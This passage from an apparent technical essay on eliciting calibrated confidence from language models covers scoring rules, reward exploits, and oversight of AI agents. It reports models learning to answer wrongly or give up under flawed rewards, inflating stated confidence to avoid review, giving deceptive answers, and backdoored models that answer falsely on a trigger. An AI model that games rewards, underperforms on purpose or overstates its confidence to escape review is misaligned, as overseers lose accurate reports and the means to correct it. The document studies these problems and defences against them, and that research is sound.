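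Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence doesn't automatically make a model report its confidence truthfully. For example, the penalty could be the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so that stating 90% incurs a penalty of 0.1 for a right answer and 0.9 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then incur an average penalty of 0.42 by stating 70%, but only 0.30 by stating 100%. It minimizes its average penalty by stating 100% whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and 0% whenever that chance is below 50%.

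### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores work

The Brier score squares the gap. If q is the stated confidence, the model loses (1 − q)² on a right answer and q² on a wrong one. Its expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) writes the score in this form. The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise. The honest report therefore scores highest, and a report that is 10 percentage points too high or too low reduces the score by 0.01.

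The logarithmic score pays ln q on a right answer and ln(1 − q) on a wrong one. Both are negative or zero. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The expected reward rises with q when q is below p and falls when q is above p, so it again peaks at the honest report, q = p. The table gives expected rewards for a model with a 70% chance of being right.

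| Stated confidence | Correctness only | Absolute gap | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The two proper scores differ most near certainty. Someone who states 100% when the true chance is 95% loses only 0.0025 in expected Brier reward, but has an infinite expected loss under the logarithmic score. In the billing example, where the threshold is 98%, that 5-point error determines whether the overseer pays for a review. The Brier score therefore gives only a weak incentive for accuracy in the range that matters most when failures are expensive.

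Leonard Savage described the general pattern in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971). For any fixed report, the expected reward plotted against p is a straight line from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one. Under a proper score, the honest report gives the highest expected reward at every p, so the expected reward for honesty forms a curve that bends upwards and touches each report's line where p equals that report. A dishonest report lowers the expected reward by the vertical distance from the curve to that report's line. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007) extended this account from yes-or-no events to forecasts of almost any kind.

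### When the model also chooses the answer

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model that is unsure of the right answer can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong one and reporting zero confidence in it. This is possible because the model chooses the answer it is scored on, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over the weather. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, an honest confidence report scores −p(1 − p) on average. At p = 50% that is −0.25, compared with 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

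Sabotage increases the model's expected reward on every question where it is less than certain, and training can teach the model to do it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with several rewards. The model solved 95.4% of the easy problems in BigMath, a mathematics dataset, after training for correctness, but only 0.03% after training on the Brier score alone.

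Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair this by adding the reward for correctness back in. The model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and pays the Brier penalty in both cases. An honest report then has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true chance. The balance between the two parts matters. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, and on those questions the deliberately wrong answer pays better again.

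| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus penalty | Correctness minus double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Even the sound version only weakly rewards progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 20% adds 0.04 to the expected reward, compared with 0.20 under a reward for correctness alone.

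### A test for rewards that a model can exploit

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things:

- f rises with c and g falls, so confidence helps on right answers and hurts on wrong ones.
- The honest report earns the most. This fixes the exchange rate between the two rewards: where the model raises its confidence slightly, the loss on a wrong answer must be c/(1 − c) times the gain on a right one. At 80%, it must be four times as large.
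- The expected reward of an honest report rises with the chance of being right. The slope of that expected reward turns out to be f(c) − g(c), so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

Since f rises and g falls, the last condition is hardest to meet at the lowest confidence, so a developer only needs to check it there. Under the Brier score alone, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so that reward fails the condition. With a bonus for correctness added, both earn 0 and the reward just passes. If the Brier penalty is then doubled, the right answer earns −1 again and the reward fails. The logarithmic score fails no matter how large the bonus for correctness is, because the penalty for a right answer with zero confidence is infinite. This is why Damani and colleagues' proof covers only scores with a limited range.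 A developer can still use the logarithmic score by shrinking the penalty and barring reports very close to 0% or 100%.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows how often it answered correctly. The document questions come with source texts, two of which the researchers removed at random. DeepMath is another set of math problems.

| Reward | Documents, easy | Documents, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
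|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

On the document questions, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for an exploit that increases reward only when success is unlikely. On DeepMath, the model gave up completely, even on easy problems that it could otherwise solve more than half the time. On BigMath, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, although the exploit would also have increased reward on the hard problems. A developer who tested the doubled penalty only on BigMath would have missed the problem.

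A model that gives up may answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is perfectly calibrated, so ECE and the Brier score would look excellent even though the model hadn't done the work the overseer needed. Anyone who trains a model on a confidence score therefore has to compare its accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained only for correctness.

The exploit doesn't arise when a model gives a probability for every option on a fixed list, because the model has no single answer that it could deliberately get wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this kind for routing court documents to the right office. When the correct labels are known, a developer can train such a model directly on a proper score. Direct training has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, with less random variation during training.

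### How well the repaired reward works

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 training questions whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They rewarded one copy of the model for correctness alone and another for correctness minus the Brier penalty. For comparison, they trained a separate model to rate the first copy's answers. They tested the models on six other sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

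| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with separate rater | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

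Training for correctness alone made the model's confidence useless. Its ECE of 0.37 equaled its error rate and its AUROC was at chance, so it must have stated close to 100% on nearly every answer. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Discrimination improved less. The model's Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24.

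A second experiment trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Compared with training for correctness, the combined reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Here the separate rater ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short warm-up on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis closed that gap but reduced accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. A rater fitted to past outcomes may therefore do as well as retraining the model if an overseer's tasks stay much the same. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the combined reward had a higher AUROC than the rater in both experiments.

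### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a different incentive. They would add a confidence target t to the instructions of ordinary benchmarks and score answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering is then worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have long used penalties like these.

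This game has the same structure as the accept-or-review rule. In the billing example, accepting a good fix without review saves $20, and accepting a bad one costs $980 more than a review would have. That loss is 49 times the saving, and 49 is the penalty for a target of 98%.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show how the penalties relate to proper scores. They first rescale the game so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 2t − 1, which leaves the best choice at every target unchanged. Now suppose the model states a confidence c, and a program plays the game for it at every target from 0 to 1, answering when t is below c and declining when t is above. The declined games contribute c − c² on average. A right answer adds c to that and a wrong one subtracts c, so the average rewards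 are

right: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
wrong: −c².

This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Training a model on it in effect prepares the model for every possible threshold at once, with equal weight on each. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward that passes their test is a weighted average of such games, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

A developer can therefore choose weights to suit the decisions overseers will make. Wu and colleagues tried a version that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic score with limits at both ends. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, this version improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds, more than equal weighting did. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.854 against 0.902.

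### Making one kind of error more expensive

Honesty is the best policy under every proper score, but training never reaches the best policy exactly, so it matters which mistakes are cheap. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, overstating and understating by the same amount cost the same. Tan and colleagues construct a range of safe rewards on either side of it. At one end, overconfidence is the cheaper mistake, and at the far extreme the reward ignores confidence and pays only for correctness. At the other end is a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which pays

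right: c
wrong: c + ln(1 − c).

If the true chance is 80%, overstating it as 90% under the hybrid lowers expected reward by 0.039, about twice the 0.019 reduction from understating it as 70%.

Three small models mostly followed these incentives after training. Those trained at the overconfident end stated more confidence relative to their accuracy than those trained at the underconfident end, except for one model on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers distorted the results. An overseer with a high threshold would usually prefer the underconfident end, since a needless review does far less harm than an accepted failure. However, Qwen 2.5 3B got 33.1% of easy DeepMath problems right after training with the hybrid, compared with 53.1% after training for correctness. The hybrid passes the test for exploits, so an incentive to answer wrongly can't explain the drop, but the reward may still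 be hard to learn from.

### Telling a model about the score

Overseers who use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they could tell it in the prompt that they will score its confidence. Economists who pay people according to proper scoring rules have found two problems with this approach.

The first is attitude to risk. The derivations assume that the forecaster maximises the average payment, but most people will accept a lower average for a safer result. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure and is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, they do best to report about 74%, because a less extreme report narrows the gap between the two possible payments. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009), proposed measuring how each person distorts their reports on events with known probabilities and then correcting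 for it.

The second problem is that people may misunderstand the score. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) studied a quadratic score that pays in chances to win a prize, which in theory removes the effect of risk attitudes. Participants knew the true probabilities, so the researchers could tell when a report was false. Detailed information about the incentives led to more false reports, typically shifted towards 50%. Telling human experts plainly that honest reports pay best may work better than showing them the formula.

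Reinforcement learning avoids both problems to some extent, since the model doesn't need to understand the score and the algorithm is designed to raise the average reward, but details of the algorithm can still distort the result. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec traced overconfidence on uncertain outcomes to a common step, dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which Tan and colleagues left out.

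Mentioning a score in a prompt does not actually reward the model. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can assume people prefer more money to less, but cannot make a comparable assumption about a language model. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, with and without telling them that they would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more. The comparison did not measure whether the answers improved. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 results agree with Dai and Wang's finding that telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference.

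Yamin and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, to make the diagnosis. Adding a model's diagnosis to its stated probability improved predictions of the true condition, reducing squared error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of the information the models used, though only a little for GPT-5, the stronger model.

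Prompts that state a penalty for wrong answers have done no better. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompts allowed "I don't know" and set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 99%. Raising the penalty hardly changed the models' behaviour. They typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

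Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with different fixed penalties. Without a penalty, 11.4% of all responses were wrong. With a penalty of 10, only 2.75% were wrong, and the model declined 34% of the problems. But too large a penalty can make a model useless. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline everything.

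Damani and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison of prompting and training on the same questions. Instructing the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis and 0.03 with it.

Training one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states has proved harder. When Wu and colleagues varied the target during training and stated it in the prompt, the model's refusal rate hardly depended on the target, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues' model did refuse more as the penalty rose, but its refusal rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the full range of penalties, compared with 34 for separately trained copies. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*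 (2026) reports a training method that does teach models to adapt to stated targets.

Training a model to state its confidence avoids this difficulty, because the overseer can apply any threshold afterwards. But in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, models trained for one particular penalty scored higher under that kind of penalty than a model trained to state its confidence, especially when errors were penalised very heavily. An overseer might therefore prefer a specialised model if the seriousness of errors rarely changes, but one who oversees many kinds of task needs the stated confidence.

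### The limits of a trained-in score

If training succeeds completely, the model's stated confidence on tasks like those in training equals the rate at which the grader passes comparable answers, given the information the model can use. An overseer may be relying on the stated confidence for more than that.

A model trained to report its confidence honestly may or may not keep doing so on new tasks. Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on the other sets. It also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on obscure facts, where it got only 5.8% of the answers right. Training had improved its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and its Brier score from 0.76 to 0.34, which Wu and colleagues present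 as evidence that calibration is a transferable skill. The model did get better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but its confidence was still much too high overall. Stating 6% for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.05.

**Wrong grading.** The score trains the model to predict the grader. If the grader rejects a share b of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the best report is

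q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

A grader that rejects 5% of right answers and makes no other mistakes teaches the model never to report more than 95% confidence, so no work would pass a threshold of 98%. Grading that is too lenient does more harm. If the tests for software fixes miss half of all faulty ones, the model reports 98% confidence in a fix that has a 96% chance of being right. The fix passes the billing threshold, even though its expected loss is $40 and a review costs $20. The formula treats the grader's mistakes as random, but a model can also learn which wrong answers get through. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept confident wrong answers. A model that learns to produce such answers is rewarded for both correctness and high confidence.

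Proper scoring rules need a known outcome, so they can't directly score confidence in answers that can't be checked. But a grade for a whole task can sometimes train confidence in its parts. Wu and colleagues had a model rate its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, but graded only the final answer. Multiplying the ratings to get an overall confidence let the model express doubt by lowering every rating a little, since ten steps at 80% give 11% overall. Using the lowest rating instead forced it to place its doubt on a particular step. With GPT-5 judging which steps were right, the AUROC for steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest rating.

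This training still depends on a final answer that someone can check. Nobody can grade a recommended company strategy as simply right or wrong, and the consequences of a design decision may take years to appear. Developers can use human ratings instead, but the model then learns to report the chance that a rater will approve, which may be quite different from the chance that the advice is good.

The derivations also assume that the model gains nothing from its report except the score. This is false if reporting high confidence makes its work more likely to be accepted.

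## When the model gains from being trusted

Suppose a developer trains an agent with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence and adds a small bonus whenever its work passes without review. The stated confidence then affects the reward both through its accuracy and through the overseer's decision whether to review. An agent that correctly estimates its chance of success at 90% may therefore get the most reward by stating 98%.

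Distortion is a gap between a model's estimate of its chances of success and the confidence it states, while honest error is a gap between that estimate and how often it succeeds. If a model states 98% confidence in its work but succeeds 85% of the time, the 13-point gap could be honest error, distortion or both, and no calibration score can separate them. Better feedback can reduce honest error, but a model that gains from distortion may continue to distort even if its estimates are accurate.

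### A scored agent that still inflates

In the billing example, suppose the overseer accepts any fix with a stated confidence of at least 98%. The agent's fix has a 90% chance of being correct, and acceptance adds 0.02 to the agent's reward, on the Brier score's scale. The last column shows the agent's expected reward if the developer also subtracts 0.02 for every acceptance.

| Stated confidence | Decision | Brier penalty | Bonus | Expected reward | With the charge |
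|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | review | −0.0900 | 0 | −0.0900 | −0.0900 |
| 98% | accept | −0.0964 | 0.02 | −0.0764 | −0.0964 |

Inflating costs the agent 0.0064, the square of 8 percentage points, and gains it 0.02. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, state the general condition. If acceptance is worth b and the Brier penalty has weight η, raising a report by d to reach the threshold pays whenever

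b > ηd².

The agent receives the full bonus as soon as its reported confidence reaches the threshold, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero. So however large the developer makes η, some work will be close enough to the threshold for the agent to gain by exaggerating. With the figures above, the agent gains by adding up to 14 points, so the overseer accepts fixes with a true chance of success as low as 84%. A fix at 84% has an expected loss of $160, compared with $20 for a review. If the penalty is ten times as large, the agent can still gain by adding up to 4.5 points, and the worst fixes accepted have an expected loss of about $65.

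Charging an agent for whatever it gains from a decision restores honesty because the agent no longer benefits from changing that decision. Boutilier (2011) developed this remedy in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, using the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to expect rain. Boutilier proves that honest reporting is always the forecaster's best strategy only if the mayor pays a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision actually taken. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how likely rain must be for the mayor to move the ceremony.

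The mayor does need to know how much the forecaster stands to gain, and even small errors matter. If the developer in the billing example charges 0.015 instead of 0.02, the remaining 0.005 still makes it worthwhile for the model to inflate its estimate by up to 7 points. A developer knows the size of any bonus written into an AI agent's reward, but may not know what else in training favoured accepted work.

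### Raising the threshold to allow for inflation

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an overseer who can't charge the agent and controls only the rule for accepting work. They prove that if any rule can perfectly separate good work from bad, the overseer's best rule gives the agent a reason to misreport. If the chance of acceptance instead rose linearly from 0 to 1 with stated confidence, a bonus of 0.02 would raise every report by one point, which the overseer could subtract. But the overseer would then accept half of the work rated at 50%.

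Since the inflation is predictable, an overseer can correct for it by raising the threshold for accepting work. Suppose a failure is as bad as having to do four reviews, so the right threshold is 75%. With a bonus of 0.02, an agent whose chance of success is exactly 75% just breaks even by stating 89%, and an agent with a lower chance would lose by stating that much. An overseer who accepts only reports of 89% or more therefore accepts exactly the work with a true chance of at least 75%. These decisions are right even though the reports are still distorted, with 89% now standing for any true chance from 75% to 89%.

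The method needs room above the threshold, and high thresholds leave very little. The table shows Lovén and Tarkoma's formula applied to the Brier score with a bonus of 0.02.

| Right threshold | Lowest true chance at which inflating to it pays | Raised bar | Largest bonus a raised bar can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61% | 89% | 0.0625 |
| 90% | 76% | none | 0.01 |
| 98% | 84% | none | 0.0004 |

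The logarithmic score always leaves room to raise the bar, because its penalty for unjustified certainty has no limit. With a bonus of 0.02 on that scale, the raised bar for a 98% threshold would be about 99.7%. Models that mostly report multiples of five are unlikely to distinguish 98% from 99.7% reliably.

### When the decision determines which forecasts get scored

A proper score can also fail when the forecaster has no stake in the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays the expert for improving a forecast, but it can score only the forecast for the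 project it chooses.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert didn't change that forecast. If the expert reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect a payment of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues credit this insight to Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who published it in 2010.

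The same thing can happen in oversight if the overseer learns outcomes only for the work it reviews. If it applies the Brier penalty to that work alone, an agent with a 90% chance of being correct expects a penalty of 0.09 if it is honest, and none if it states 98% and avoids review. Now suppose the overseer adds 1 to every score it gives. Being reviewed then raises the agent's expected score, so an agent with a 99% chance of being correct does better to state 97% and be reviewed. Adding 1 wouldn't change the agent's incentives if the overseer scored all work, but here it determines whether the agent overstates or understates its confidence.

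Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty requires the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, including options that look bad. For an overseer, this means sometimes checking how work turned out when the usual rule would leave it unchecked. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a way to need fewer of these checks. The chance of a check depends on what the agent reports, and is set so that every agent faces a proper score on average, even though many are never checked.

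### How models respond to stated incentives

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models behave as this theory predicts. Six agents, built on two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places, and the coordinator chose the most confident. They fixed each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs.

When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence rose by 22 points compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed. In another test, the researchers showed the agents the expected payoff of every possible report. Then 75.3% crossed with the Brier score alone, compared with 2.1% with a charge of the kind Boutilier proposed.

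The models therefore followed the incentives in both directions, at least when the prompt spelled them out. The 2.1% is encouraging, but it overstates how well the remedy would work in practice, because the researchers had set the value of selection themselves and could cancel it exactly.

### The Confidence Game

Most users can't charge an agent or score its reports, but they can stop using it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask whether the agent's concern for its reputation is enough to keep it honest. In their game, a user and an agent play two rounds, with one task in each. The user either does the task, which takes effort but always works, or delegates it to the agent for a fee.

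| What happens | User's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The user does the task | 0.50 | 0 |
| The user delegates and the agent succeeds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The user delegates and the agent fails | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Delegating is better for the user when the chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), and it reports one of those two figures. Able agents get easy tasks 80% of the time, and less able ones 20%. Some agents always report truthfully, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and sees only the report and, if they delegate, the outcome.

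Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent will not report honestly in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour. If the user expected honesty, a failure after the agent reported an 85% chance of success would look like bad luck, since such tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent could then claim 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. In the last round, the agent has even less reason to be honest because it no longer has a reputation to protect.

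Reputation restrains an agent if one failure would lose it the user's trust. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to the current fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next one. A false claim on a hard task gains δ and has an 85% chance of losing 1 − δ, so the agent always inflates when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46. Below that, it inflates only some of the time. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it inflates on every hard task, however much it values the future.

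An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, but only in unusual circumstances. It earns a fee only if the user delegates, so reporting low confidence on an easy task makes sense only if the user trusts a low report at least as much as a high one. That requires the user to think honest agents are a minority, because honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, which makes a high report evidence that the task is easy.

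### What the experiment found

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success for each task, so it didn't have to estimate its own ability. Over 4,000 trials with different levels of trust and values of δ, it claimed the high figure on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones. In conditions where an agent should always inflate according to the theory, the model did so 71.6% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

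If every agent reported at these rates, an able agent that stated 85% would have a 76% chance of success, while a less able agent that stated 85% would have a 36% chance. A user who requires at least a 60% chance of success should accept the first agent's work and refuse the second's.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the reports at face value would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have added. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so the user couldn't recover it even by knowing about the inflation. However, about two thirds of the total loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assumed that strategic agents always inflate rather than measuring what the model would do. The rate of inflation also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The headline figure is 56%, and four other versions of the prompt produced rates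 between 62% and 86%.

A second experiment used real mathematics questions, for which the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. The researchers asked each question once outside the game and once as part of it.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 9.6 | 19.2 |
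| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong, in points | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy of answers rated 90% or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but stated confidence rose by less than 4 points. The rest of the increase came from a fall in accuracy that the researchers could not explain, so the extra overconfidence shouldn't all be attributed to distorted reports. Confidence also became less closely linked to accuracy, which is more troubling because recalibration can't fix it.

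### How far the game describes deployed models

The prompt in the main experiment told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The results show that a model will distort its confidence when its instructions encourage it to. A deployed coding agent receives no fee when someone accepts its work, and the results don't show that it would distort its confidence when a user simply asks how sure it is.

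Training could still produce something similar. If human raters prefer confident answers, or a developer rewards agents for work that passes review, training favours high stated confidence whether or not the work is good. Arghal and colleagues point to earlier studies in which tuning on human feedback made models flattering or manipulative. Even without such rewards, commercial pressure can have the same effect if a developer keeps choosing the version that users rely on most. The model might then inflate its confidence as a learned habit, without reasoning about the user.

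### Confidence reports under deception

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidently Deceptive* that models' stated confidence was often true even when their answers were deceptive. They asked three open models how likely each of their answers was to be factually correct and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Some prompts requested false answers. Others put the model under pressure, such as a conflict of interest, without asking for anything false.

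When the models deceived, they tended to rate their answers higher for being defensible than for being correct. In one set of scenarios, asking Qwen3-32B for a false answer lowered its stated chance of being correct by 81 points. A low stated chance was a good sign of deception, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had requested falsehoods and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. A fresh copy of the model also gave the same answers low ratings without seeing the original instructions.

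An overseer should therefore ask how likely the work is to be correct rather than how strongly the model stands by it. Answers to the second question may also mislead people. When human judges compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said in 78% of cases they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated easier to defend.

High stated belief is much weaker evidence of honesty. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a harmless trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be correct. The main tests also didn't reward models for claiming that their answers were true, whereas an agent that gains from having its work accepted has an incentive to make that claim. High confidence therefore doesn't rule out deception, though low confidence is still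 a good reason to review the work, whether it reflects deception or ordinary doubt.

### Error or strategy

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish misleading output that is a side effect of training from misleading output that a model selects because it serves a goal. The same overconfident sentence can fit either description. To call the output strategic, they require evidence that the system has an objective, represents the misleading output as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason.

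Little of the overconfidence measured so far meets that standard, and much of it has a simpler explanation. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents reviewing software fixes were badly overconfident even though they had no evident stake in acceptance. Models were also underconfident on easy questions, which would be odd if they were seeking approval. Cacioli found a large gap between internal and stated confidence in a small model that was only answering trivia questions, so such a gap doesn't prove that a model is being strategic.

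Ordinary overconfidence is roughly stable for a given model and kind of task, so an overseer can measure it and correct for it. A strategic model might instead report its confidence honestly on low-stakes tasks, building a good record, and overstate it on the few tasks that affect its goals. Its past calibration would then be a poor guide to its reliability in high-stakes decisions, where the overseer most needs accurate confidence reports.

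Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. For routine work that resembles past work, the evidence supports treating overconfidence as error and recalibrating the model's reported confidence. When accepting a single wrong answer would be very serious, the lack of proof that today's deployed models misreport their confidence strategically is not enough to justify relying on it.

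An overseer can test for distortion by asking the model how confident it is in the same finished work under two conditions that differ only in what the report decides. Shi and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the main ways to detect strategic deception. If the model consistently reported higher confidence when the report decided whether the work was accepted, that would be evidence of distortion. Finding no difference is less informative, because the model may assume that its report matters in both conditions.

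### Removing the motive

The most direct remedy is to make the agent's reward independent of the overseer's decision. In training, a developer can grade the work on whether it succeeds, apply the Brier penalty to both accepted and reviewed work, and give no bonus for avoiding review. The agent then loses nothing when its work is reviewed, so it has no reason to overstate its confidence. The developer should also not measure success by a reviewer's approval if the reviewer can see the agent's stated confidence, because that confidence could influence the grade.

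The overseer can also get the estimate from a model that has no stake in the result. Boutilier similarly recommends human experts whose interests match the decision-maker's or are small by comparison. A fresh copy of the agent gains nothing in the current task if the work is accepted, but it will keep any habit of inflating estimates that the agent learned in training. A model from another developer avoids that problem, although it will have its own errors.

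If the agent must have a stake, as when several agents compete for a job, the overseer can subtract the value of winning from the agent's reward. How well this works depends on how accurately the overseer knows that value. Leaving the threshold out of the prompt is easier and also keeps the agent from anchoring on it. But Boutilier shows that secrecy only weakens the motive to misreport, since a forecaster who can guess roughly where the threshold lies may still gain by reporting a number above it.

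## Combining confidence reports from several runs or models

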